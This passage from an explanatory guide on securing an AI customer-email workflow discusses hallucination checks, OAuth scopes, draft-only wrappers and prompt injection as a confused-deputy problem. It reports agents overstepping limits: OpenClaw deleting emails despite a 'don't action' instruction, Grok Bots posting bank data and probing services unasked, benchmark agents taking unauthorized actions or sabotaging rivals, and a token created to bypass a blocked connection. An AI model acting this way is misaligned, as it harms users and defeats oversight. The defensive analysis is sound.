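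| Qwen3-32B, with added training | peer reviews (*HalluPeer*) | 1.7% | 100% | 7% |
| Claim verifier | claims with sources (*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*) | – | 86% | 40% |
| Value matching | texts from records (Răduță and colleagues) | 64% | 95% | 65% |
| Value matching | answers to questions (Răduță and colleagues) | 18% | 91% | 21% |

The shares of bad items, and the share of correct flags for the peer reviews, are calculated from the published rates. Claude's result is the most encouraging for a team whose drafts are mostly good, but it caught 17 of only 20 cases, so the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 97%.

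Model judges also did better than value matching when Răduță and colleagues ran both on the same 2,700 answers. They measured how often each method gave a randomly chosen faulty answer a worse score than a faultless one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Value matching did so 64% of the time, and two fairly small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, did so about 84% of the time. The company behind the study sells a system that combines the two methods, so it had no obvious interest in a result that favours the judge alone.

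Results from 2025 are weaker. On a set of human-labelled claims, *HalluGuard* (2025) reports scores of 77.6% for Qwen3-32B and 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B, a smaller specialised model. Each score is the average of the share of unsupported claims the model caught and the share of supported claims it passed. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six models on real user conversations and concluded that they were not reliable enough to detect hallucinations without further training.

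Some of the difference may come from the tests rather than the models. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a score reflects both the detector and the benchmark, because benchmarks define errors differently and draw on different kinds of text. They show the same prediction scoring from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by the character, word, name or sentence. A shop therefore can't take a catch rate from any of these studies, and would have to label the errors in a few hundred of its own drafts and count how many the detector catches.

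### Errors that two models share

Suppose the shop adds a second check that catches 80% of the bad drafts that reach it. Of the ten bad drafts that passed the first check, two would remain. If the second check also wrongly flags 4% of good drafts, it would hold about 36 more of them.

The estimate that two bad drafts remain assumes that the second check catches drafts the first check missed as often as it catches other bad drafts. If five of the ten drafts the first check missed contain faults that neither check can detect, those five pass. The second check catches four of the other five, so six bad drafts remain.

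Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

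The researchers then used one model's answers to mark those of the others. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. For the shop, a larger model from the same company as the drafting model would be a convenient judge but probably a poor choice. The test was harsher than the shop's case in one respect, because the judges had only their own answers to go by. A judge with the order record can check a price against it, though it can still misread an ambiguous email in the same way as the drafting model.

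Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. For *n* judges with an average error correlation ρ, the researchers estimate the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as

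n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For these three judges, that gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 independent judges. Ten openly available judges, with a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5. These correlations are between judges, and the study did not measure whether a judge shares the errors of the model whose text it checks. Using judges from several providers made little difference, since judges from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models with one another. Mixing the leading models with weaker open ones reduced the correlation, but the mixed group's majority was right on 91.5% of those pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

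*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that even two different kinds of judge, language models and specialised decision models, make some of the same errors. Its data cannot separate the possible causes, which include similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the people who supplied the labels.

A comparison with the order record is more likely to be independent of the model's errors, because code that subtracts one amount from another isn't affected by how plausible a sentence sounds. When Răduță and colleagues averaged the value-matching score with a judge's score, the combination ranked faulty answers no better than the judge alone. They suggest letting each check hold a draft on its own. A wrong amount would then stop the email even if the judge scored the reply highly, but the shop would also hold more good drafts.

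### Trying again, and stopping

When a draft fails a check, the workflow can call the model again and include the reason, for instance that the reply has $83 where the record has $38. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) lists customer communications among the uses for this loop of drafting, evaluating and revising. It advises developers to set a maximum number of rounds and a quality threshold beforehand, because an evaluator can keep finding small faults long after the text has stopped improving. It also recommends using an exact tool, where one exists, instead of an evaluator model.

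Gupta found that one round of repair raised the share of claims that passed from 19.7% to 28.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 52.1% to 54.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It made no clear difference for Llama-3.3-70B, and neither did a second round for Sonnet. The low pass rates are mostly due to a rule about which type of evidence each type of claim must cite, so they don't show how many emails would fail. Although Sonnet's pass rate rose, its number of verified claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67, so the reader got less checked information. In the shop, a redraft could similarly pass because the model left out the sentence about the refund.

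Each retry also gives a bad draft another chance to get past an imperfect check. In the illustration, the check caught 40 bad drafts and missed 10. If the model repeats each mistake in different words and the check again catches 80%, the first retry lets eight bad drafts through and the second about six more, raising the total from 10 to about 24. This is the worst case, since the model will correct many faults once the request names them. An exact comparison doesn't have this weakness, because $83 never matches $38, however often the model writes it. Since Gupta also found no clear gain from a second repair, one retry is a reasonable cap for the shop.

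After that the workflow should stop without sending a reply or issuing a refund, store the draft with the list of failed checks, and put the email in the owner's queue. If a check crashes or the judge doesn't answer in time, the workflow should treat this as a failure. Otherwise an overloaded judge would let every draft through. Meanwhile, the customer can receive a short acknowledgement that the owner wrote in advance. Gupta likewise suggests a fixed template for cases where no claim survives. After one repair, no claim survived in 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations and 1.3% of Sonnet's.

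Gupta's system deletes the claims that fail and shows the rest of the explanation, rather than holding all of it. In an email, this can change the meaning. For example, deleting the second sentence of "We will refund your $38. Please send the kettle back first" leaves an unconditional promise.

Stopping more often is only worthwhile if the check is good at finding errors. Răduță and colleagues simulated holding back the half of the answers with the worst value-matching scores. The share of faultless answers rose only from 65.1% among all answers to 76.0% among those kept. At those rates, the shop's owner would have 20 emails a day to answer by hand, and about a quarter of the replies that went out would still contain an error.

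### What the text cannot show

If the workflow sends a completely accurate reply about the kettle to the customer's sister, all the checks on the text still pass, because the recipient isn't part of the text. Code can compare the recipient with the order record, and a model can judge the whole action, including the address and the amount, but both need information that the reply doesn't contain.

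An email can also reach someone who shouldn't read it, even when the amount is correct and the address matches the record. If an aunt ordered the kettle as a wedding present and shares an email account with the couple, they could learn what she spent by reading "We have refunded the $38 you paid."

A draft can also reveal something true that the owner wanted to keep private. For example, she may have added the note "third cracked lid from this batch, claim against supplier pending" to the order. The drafting model receives the order record and writes a reply saying that other buyers had the same problem and that the shop is in dispute with its supplier. This agrees with the record and contains no personal data or promises. A judge that checks for unsupported claims would pass it, and might even score it higher than a vaguer apology. A rule against mentioning suppliers would block it, but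 only if the owner had thought to add one. Leaving internal notes out of the request to the model would be safer. Otherwise, whether the draft can be sent depends on what the owner is willing to disclose, and she may not know that until she reads it.

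## Limiting what the workflow's credentials allow

The checks at step 4 stop a bad draft only if the later steps act on the results. A bug that skips a check, or an instruction hidden in an email, can still cause the workflow to send an unwanted message. If the workflow's credentials don't allow it to send mail, the same bug leaves a draft in a folder.

### Consent, tokens and scopes

Google and Microsoft both use OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the owner's password. The developer registers the workflow with the provider and lists the scopes it needs. A scope specifies a kind of data and a level of access, such as reading mail. When the owner connects her account, the provider shows her a consent screen with the workflow's name and scopes. If she agrees, the workflow receives an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to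 every request. The mail service rejects any request that the token's scopes do not cover.

Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scopes they can, and says users more readily agree to limited, clearly described ones. An app's permissions can grow later. According to Microsoft, an app may ask for permissions when the developer registers it or while it is running, so the owner may see a second consent screen months after the first, when she has stopped reading them closely.

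Access tokens usually expire after about an hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. Customers also write at night, so the workflow needs a refresh token to get new access tokens while the owner is asleep. In Microsoft's system, an app gets a refresh token by requesting a scope called *offline_access*. The scope adds no permissions, but it lets the app keep using the data when the user isn't there. Microsoft's sign-in library requests it by default.

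The owner can revoke access in her account settings. The refresh token then stops working, but an access token already issued may keep working until it expires, so in an emergency she should also stop the workflow. Until she revokes access, the token keeps the permissions she granted, even if she has changed her mind. If she agreed to sending in March and told her developer in June that she wanted drafts only, the token can still send in October.

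### In whose name the workflow acts

A program can act as the user, so that the service records only the user's name. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes this approach to running scientific computations on shared machines. The system creates a new token for the scientist at the start of each session, and every job carries her identity, whether she or an AI agent submitted it. The computing centre can attribute each job to a person, and the agent can do only what the scientist could do herself.

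That limit suits a scientist with an ordinary account on somebody else's cluster, but it would do little for the shop, where the owner can refund every order and delete every email. A workflow signed in with her password could do the same, and the mail service could not easily distinguish its messages from hers.

With OAuth, the workflow has its own identity and acts on behalf of the user who authorized it. The provider knows which program is making a request and for whom, and the scopes can be much narrower than the user's own rights. The user can also revoke the workflow's access without changing their password. Customers notice no difference, because the replies still come from the shop's address.

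Microsoft calls this a delegated permission. Many of its permissions also have an application version, which works without a signed-in user and is much broader. The delegated version of *Mail.Send* lets an app send mail as the person who signed in, while the application version lets it send mail as anyone in the organisation. An administrator must consent to the application version and can restrict it to particular mailboxes. In a shop with three employees, a developer might choose the application version because it is easier to run overnight. If the developer then forgot the restriction, the reply workflow could send mail as any of the three.

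### Drafting without sending

Suppose the owner wants the workflow to save replies in her drafts folder for her to read and send herself. Whether its credentials alone can let it write drafts but not send them depends on her mail provider.

| Permission | Read incoming mail | Create drafts | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail: *gmail.readonly* | yes | no | no |
| Gmail: *gmail.send* | no | no | yes |
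| Gmail: *gmail.compose* | no | yes | yes |
| Gmail: *gmail.modify* | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft: *Mail.Read* | yes | no | no |
| Microsoft: *Mail.ReadWrite* | yes | yes | no |
| Microsoft: *Mail.Send* | no | no | yes |

Gmail has no scope that allows an app to create drafts without also allowing it to send mail. Google describes *gmail.compose* as "Manage drafts and send emails", and the equivalent scope for Gmail add-ons also combines the two. An app with *gmail.send* can send mail without being able to read any. Google classes *gmail.compose* as restricted and *gmail.send* only as sensitive, so a developer who wants only drafts goes through the stricter review and receives permission to send as well.

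A clumsy workaround is to give the workflow the scopes *gmail.readonly* and *gmail.insert*, the second of which lets an app add messages to the user's mailbox. The workflow could then leave each proposed reply in the inbox as a message to the owner, who would copy the text into a reply of her own. With 40 emails a day, she would probably soon ask the developer for an easier method.

In Microsoft's system, the owner can let a workflow save replies in the drafts folder without letting it send them. She grants it only *Mail.ReadWrite*, which, according to its description, "Does not include permission to send mail". Sending requires *Mail.Send*.

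*Mail.ReadWrite* is still broader than the job, because it also lets an app read, change and delete the owner's mail. In *Mail.Write permission granularity*, the developer poiuytrez (2021) asked Microsoft for a permission that would only write messages, and pointed out that Google had one, *gmail.insert*. Microsoft's reference still lists no such permission. A newer permission, *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite*, lets an app change the contents of messages that are no longer drafts, and needs an administrator's consent. It also includes everything *Mail.ReadWrite* allows, as Thomas Mechelke of Microsoft's Exchange team explained, so an app that needs only the extra power gets the rest too.

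Third-party software can undo the separation. Nylas sells a service that connects apps to mail providers. Dishant's *Why is Mail.ReadWrite required for sending emails via Microsoft Graph API?* describes a long search for why sending through Nylas failed. It worked once the developer added *Mail.ReadWrite* to the app and to the Nylas connector, perhaps because Nylas creates a draft before sending it. Microsoft requires only *Mail.Send*, which also covers saving a copy in the "sent" folder. To send through Nylas, the app needed a permission that also let it delete its users' mail.

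### A wrapper that only creates drafts

If the provider has no draft-only scope, the developer can enforce the limit with a wrapper. This is a small program that holds the token and offers the rest of the workflow a shorter list of functions than the token would allow. For Gmail, the list could have one entry:

```python
def create_draft(order_number, body):
    order = look_up_order(order_number)
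    return gmail_create_draft(to=order.customer_email, text=body)
```

The wrapper contains no function for sending, so nothing the model writes can cause it to send a reply. A wrapper can also be stricter than any scope. This one takes the recipient from the order record, and a few more lines of code would cap the number of drafts per day. If the owner later wants the workflow to send the replies she has approved, the developer can put the sending function in a second program that runs only after she approves them.

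Gmail will accept a request to send from any program that has the token, so the limit holds only while the wrapper alone can read the token. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case from the security company NordLayer in which a project's instructions directed an AI coding assistant to one access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service. Once, when it found no such file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, settings in which developers often store passwords.

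A wrapper also fails if there is a second route to the same data. In another of NordLayer's cases, a company's official connection appeared to keep an assistant out of the company's internal documentation. An employee asked whether creating a new access token would work instead, and it did. NordLayer sells tools for detecting such behaviour, which gives it a reason to publicise these cases, but neither case depends on anything unusual about the models. The shop's drafting model has no tools, so it could not look for a token, but an agent with access to files could.

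Companies also use wrappers that cover many services at once. NewCore, a security company, routes its employees' agents through a gateway that asks the employee to approve each request and rejects it if there is no answer within three minutes. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that the gateway blocked 31 requests from two agents in five days, a count that comes from NewCore, which makes the gateway. The agents were trying to reach mail, chat and other services without being asked, sometimes while their owners' laptops were off. xAI, which offers the agents, attributed the requests to a feature that checks connected services in the background. The agents were using connections their owners had set up, so without the gateway the services might well have accepted every request.

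A payment credential can be limited to a single purchase. techAU's *Grok Bot can now go shopping with your money* explains that when a user approves a purchase by an agent built on Stripe's Link wallet, the wallet can issue a card number that works only for that payment. The agent never receives the details of the real card, and a number that leaks after the purchase can't be used again.

Limiting what a workflow can spend on a card does not limit other ways of paying. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* describes Annica Benning's agent, which normally sends her a link to approve before it uses a credit card. The agent bought her a bikini that she says she never approved. She had store credit from a return, and the approval step covered only cards. Similarly, a shop that caps refunds in its payment account should check whether the workflow can issue gift vouchers.

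### Passing authority on

A larger version of the shop's workflow might hand some of its work to other agents. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, arrange such systems in five layers: the person, the organisation that runs the system, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. Authority begins with the person and should shrink, or at least not grow, each time one layer passes it to the next. If *A* stands for the set of actions that each may take for this task, then

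*A*(person) ⊇ *A*(workflow) ⊇ *A*(sub-agent) ⊇ *A*(tool call).

Suppose the owner adds a sub-agent that claims compensation from the courier for parcels lost or broken in transit. The owner may do anything with the shop's accounts. The workflow may answer customers about their own orders and refund up to $50. The sub-agent needs the tracking number, the photograph of the kettle and permission to write to the courier's claims address. Each tool call covers one message about one parcel.

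In practice, the set of permitted actions often grows as work passes down to sub-agents. The easiest way to make the new sub-agent work is to give it the workflow's own token, which can also issue refunds and write to every customer. Or the sub-agent may already have a login to the courier's site from an earlier project, which lets it cancel deliveries. Surapani and colleagues say that authority can drift in sub-agents because they may have their own credentials and memories, and instructions that the person never sees. A sub-agent with its own login should take only the actions allowed by both that login and the permissions the workflow passed to it. The courier's site cannot enforce this because it receives a valid login but not the owner's instructions.

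Surapani and colleagues want code to decide at every tool call whether the person at the top of the chain authorized the action, because a valid token does not prove that they did. They also want each action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. After reviewing 89 sources, they found few documented systems that reliably meet all three requirements.

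### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights for someone who isn't entitled to them. The shop's workflow could easily become one because it acts on customers' emails and can do things customers can't, such as open another customer's order or take money from the shop's payment account. When someone emails a stranger's order number, the database checks only whether the workflow may read orders, not whether the sender may see that order.

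Surapani and colleagues regard prompt injection as a form of the same problem, in which the workflow acts on text from the bottom layer, such as an email in the inbox, with the authority of the person at the top. On this view, the dependable remedy is to let each request use only the rights of whoever caused it. For the shop, that means the lookup function itself should compare sender and customer, and return only orders placed from the sender's address. The model then could not fetch an order placed from any other address, even if it followed an injected instruction.

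### The bank balances in the company chat

Shane Mac, who runs the start-up XMTP Labs, had set up two Grok Bots, always-on agents from xAI (now SpaceXAI). One, called "Personal CFO", had access to his bank accounts. The other, "Chief of Staff", was connected to his company's Slack. In early October 2026, Mint reports, an employee sent him a screenshot of a company channel that contained his current and savings balances, the building costs of a house project, and his payments for Netflix and car insurance.

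The bank connection had very limited permissions. According to PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026), it is read-only, it runs through the intermediary Plaid so that Grok never receives the bank login, and the user can disconnect it. Because it was read-only, no money could leave Mac's account through it. Read-only access prevents changes to the account, but it doesn't restrict where a program sends the figures after reading them.

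The finance agent had no access to Slack either, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, an Austrian report that draws on the German magazine t3n. But the two agents could communicate. The finance agent was supposed to send Mac a private monthly summary. The other agent posted it in the executives' channel under Mac's name, apparently because the finance agent had the title "CFO", and other managers could read it for about two hours. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to the agents' sharing one cloud computer. This is consistent with techAU's description of the product, in which each account has one such computer, with files and a browser, and agents hand work to each other.

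The accounts differ on what triggered the post. Heute quotes Mac as writing that nobody had asked for it and that the agents were now "proactive". In a later post, quoted by Mint, he blamed an ambiguous instruction that the agent had handled badly, and Mint adds that the agent had confused chat groups with similar names. In either version, his balances could reach Slack only because the shared setup combined a connection that could read them with another that could post messages. If Heute's version is right, the second agent was also a confused deputy, because it used its permission to post on behalf of an agent that had none.

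Mac told Mint he thought he had kept personal and work separate. He had given the agents separate names and connections, but they also needed separate computers and no way to pass messages. He switched off all his personal connections, and the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem. The shop's owner would run the same risk if she added a bookkeeping agent under the account that runs her customer mail. She would have to list both agents' permissions together to see what the pair could do, because an instruction or a mistake in one can trigger actions through the other's connections.

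### What no scope can express

Scopes sort requests by operation and by kind of data. Many of the owner's limits concern something else:

| The owner's limit | Can a Gmail scope enforce it? | Can a wrapper enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete mail permanently | yes | yes |
| Draft, but don't send | no | yes |
| Write only to the customer on the order | no | yes |
| Send at most 60 messages a day | no | yes |
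| Don't mention the dispute with the supplier | no | partly, by withholding the note |
| Reply, but promise nothing | no | only by restricting the text to sentences she wrote |

A wrapper can enforce the limits in the middle of the table because code can compare an address or count messages. It also needs a daily limit on refunds. If each refund is capped at $50 and the workflow handles 40 emails a day, it could pay out $2,000 a day without breaking the cap. According to Surapani and colleagues, limiting what individually permitted actions may add up to is one of the two main problems that existing systems leave unsolved. The other is enforcement at the moment of the call.

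Credentials can't enforce a limit like "Reply, but promise nothing". An apology and a promise of a free replacement are the same operation, on the same data, to the same customer. They differ only in meaning, which neither the mail service nor the wrapper examines. Unless the owner gives up newly written replies, the limit has to go into the model's instructions, and it then holds only if the model follows them.

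## Whether models keep to limits that are only stated in words

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an AI agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to her computer and shut down its processes. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent then wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan.

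Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary because the model can take in only a limited amount of text. She believed the agent lost her instruction at that point, but was not certain that this was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed one. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails.

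The agent told Yue that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because she had just repeated the rule in her question.

### Limits lost in compaction

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Yue's explanation by giving an agent nearly the same instruction. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, and its software compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them.

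The summary had dropped the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept the rule (8%). When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, possibly because some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

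Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, then a long stretch of other work, then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while the whole conversation was visible, but after compaction, which replaced the conversation with a summary, the models broke it in 30% of runs. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as reading out a secret key. The shop's $50 refund limit is particular to one organisation. Chen used very short summaries, which increase violations. The violation rate rose from 7% to 28% when the permitted length fell from 300 words to 15.

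These losses are easy to miss in ordinary testing. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compaction barely changed the task scores of models that can take in very long texts, but of three user rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as instructions about what to build. An agent that loses a rule against deleting things can still carry on with its task, whereas it couldn't if the summary left out the task itself.

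The shop's workflow avoids the problem because code sends the complete instruction with every email. An agent that handled a week's mail in one long conversation would be exposed to the problem, unless its software kept the limits separate from the text it summarized. In a smaller test, Chen found that violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software preserves. They increased by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 when it was a memory entry. After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her rule into a memory file, which helps only if the software shows the file to the model again after each compaction.

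### Limits the model can still read

A model may also break a limit that is still in front of it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* measures how often with AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks. Each task has an authorization contract, written

𝒜 = (*I*, *C*, *O*),

where *I* is the person's instruction, *C* lists what counts as completing the task, and *O* lists the actions that would exceed the authorization. For Yue's inbox, *I* would be her request for suggestions, *C* a list of suggested deletions, and *O* deleting or archiving anything. A run is outside authorization if the agent performs at least one action in *O*.

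The researchers collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, from sources such as news reports, online forums and research papers. They turned each into a task, then made 242 variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Every task can be completed without an action in *O*, but nothing technical prevents the agent from taking one. The agent can also ask a simulated person questions. Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, which are the programs that run an agent's loop and supply its tools. That made 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

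Agents went outside their authorization in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. Among runs that completed the task, the rate was almost the same, at 19.1%, so an owner who checks only that every customer got an answer would miss these unauthorized actions.

More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%.

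The researchers also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent. Ordinary pressures led to unauthorized actions in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for malicious ones, such as an injected command or a forged approval. The ordinary pressures included an expired instruction that still seemed to apply, a tempting item next to the one in the task, and a permitted route that took longer than a forbidden one. Suppose the shop's owner tells an agent to refund delivery charges during a postal strike. If that instruction is still in the agent's memory after the strike, the agent may keep paying refunds. Models may resist an expired instruction less than an injected command because it really came from the owner.

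The result doesn't mean that prompt injection is the smaller danger. The benchmark used fixed injections, whereas a real attacker chooses the action and can keep changing the wording until something works.

In 91 other pairs, agents took the unauthorized action about as often when it would cause direct harm (17.9% of runs) as when it would not (20.8%), and the difference could be due to chance.

Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each run had exceeded the agent's authorization. A human annotator labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with it on 97. In one disagreement, the user had told the agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The annotator counted the extra details as unauthorized, but the model did not. Disagreements of this kind could move the overall rate of unauthorized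 runs by a few percentage points, but could hardly account for all of it.

### Asking the person first

In 31.8% of runs, the agent asked the person a question before completing the task. It exceeded its authorization in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area.

The link between asking and staying within limits may not be causal, because the agents chose when to ask. Some limits are easier to notice than others, and an agent that notices a limit is probably more likely both to ask about it and to stay within it. In that case, the two would be correlated even if the answer made no difference.

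In 214 of the 313 runs that included both a question and an unauthorized action, the agent asked its first question only after the first unauthorized action, too late to prevent it. Most of these runs are counted in the 14.0%, so that figure doesn't measure what happens when an agent asks before acting.

An experiment could settle the matter by requiring agents to ask for permission in a randomly chosen half of the runs, though the result would depend on who answers. The benchmark's simulated person always replies and refuses anything in *O*, while the shop's owner may be busy with a customer or may say yes without reading the question.

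### Vague requests

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates from a test of vague instructions. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a project or restarting a service. The researchers worded each task in 32 ways while keeping the environment and the correct action the same. They varied how clearly the request stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared system. They used fixed rules, rather than a model, to compare the system before and after each run.

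Depending on the configuration, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, by changing the wrong object, doing more than the task needed, or both. The paper's abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but in the detailed results the share of all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%. In the remaining runs, the agents either did the right thing or did not act, sometimes because they stopped to ask.

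Most of the errors came from unclear targets. The table gives shares of the runs in which agents acted, and a run can count in both of the last two columns.

| How the request identified the target | Correct action only | Wrong target | Broader than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its exact name | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| In the vaguest wording | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |

With the vaguest wording, several objects fitted the description, and the agents usually picked one instead of asking which the person meant. A support agent faces the same choice when the owner writes "refund her order" and the customer has two orders. Leaving the action unclear had a smaller effect, raising the wrong-target rate from 31.9% to 50.4%. Three quarters of the requests left the target at least partly unspecified, so the overall rates reflect the researchers' choice of wordings. Even when the request named the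 target exactly, agents that acted overstepped about 32% of the time.

The stakes had almost no effect on whether agents went ahead. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system.

How often agents asked depended on both the model and the software running it. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of its runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 40%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's coding program, Codex, and in 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex made asking easier by giving the model a function for asking, but they did not test this.

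The benchmark mostly used small models and switched off the confirmation steps that coding agents can offer, so its rates do not represent a typical installation. The effect of a vague target is better established, because only the wording changed. In the shop's workflow, code finds the order at step 2, so the model never has to infer which order to refund.

### Permissions wider than the assignment

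The shop's limits follow Kanchi's distinction between permitted and assigned actions. Kanchi also tested what leads an agent to use permissions outside its assignment. In a simulated software company, two agents running the same model each had to finish a release by a deadline, using a limited number of shared machines. A written record listed which release was assigned to each agent. Their permissions also let them cancel or restart the other agent's work, which would set that work back.

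Kanchi varied three things: whether an agent's reward depended on its own result or on beating the other agent, whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the other release, and whether the instructions stated what the interference would achieve. The functions for interfering were always available. The table shows the number of episodes, out of 52, in which an agent interfered.

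| Reward | Interference | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | listed, effect stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other agent | listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the other agent | listed, effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Permissions stayed the same throughout, but one model went from never interfering to interfering every time. A shop could create a similar incentive by asking a support agent to maximise its satisfaction score and listing "issue a goodwill credit: raises the score" among its options, though Kanchi did not test that case.

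The experiment put the agents in an unusually difficult position. The agent that started behind didn't finish its own release in any of 1,247 episodes, although a simulation had shown that perfect play made this possible. Kanchi therefore doesn't claim that the agents gave up a workable honest strategy.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 episodes across this test and a second one about a queue of security incidents. In the most tempting version of the second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 interfered in nine episodes out of ten. The newer models had only ten episodes each in that version, and Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was in a test. When the newer models declined to interfere, they mostly cited harm or fairness to the other agent, and they mentioned whose work it was only about 28% of the time. Those reasons might not stop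 a model from sending the shop's unauthorized discount code, which harms nobody.

Kanchi also added a program that blocked any action on the other agent's work. It stopped all interference in the second test, but an agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident to move ahead in the queue. A shop's agent could likewise describe a scratched kettle as broken and keep the refund under $50.

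### What users complain of

Users report the same problems outside the laboratory. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a model to search 163,487 posts about AI agents in eight Reddit communities, several of them about coding. They found 6,623 complaints about how an agent behaved in 4,367 posts and sorted the complaints into 23 categories.

| Complaint | Share of the 6,623 complaints |
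|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from an approved or expected plan | 11.5% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have proceeded | 1.2% |

These are shares of complaints, not of users or tasks, so they don't show that agents ignore 13% of instructions, or that agents act without asking three and a half times as often as they ask needlessly. People are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question. The search also missed about a third of the complaints that human readers found in a validation sample.

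Mittal and colleagues checked the first of these problems by surveying 73 experienced users, who read short scenarios and said whether they had encountered each kind of failure. The frequency ranking in the survey was unrelated to the ranking on Reddit. Respondents rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. They considered acting without asking both serious and hard to notice, so they may have missed some instances in their own work.

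Respondents who had experienced a failure most often proposed changing the agent's instructions to avoid a repeat (36% of proposed measures). They were more inclined to change the agent's permissions when it had overstepped its authority.

### From test rates to ordinary use

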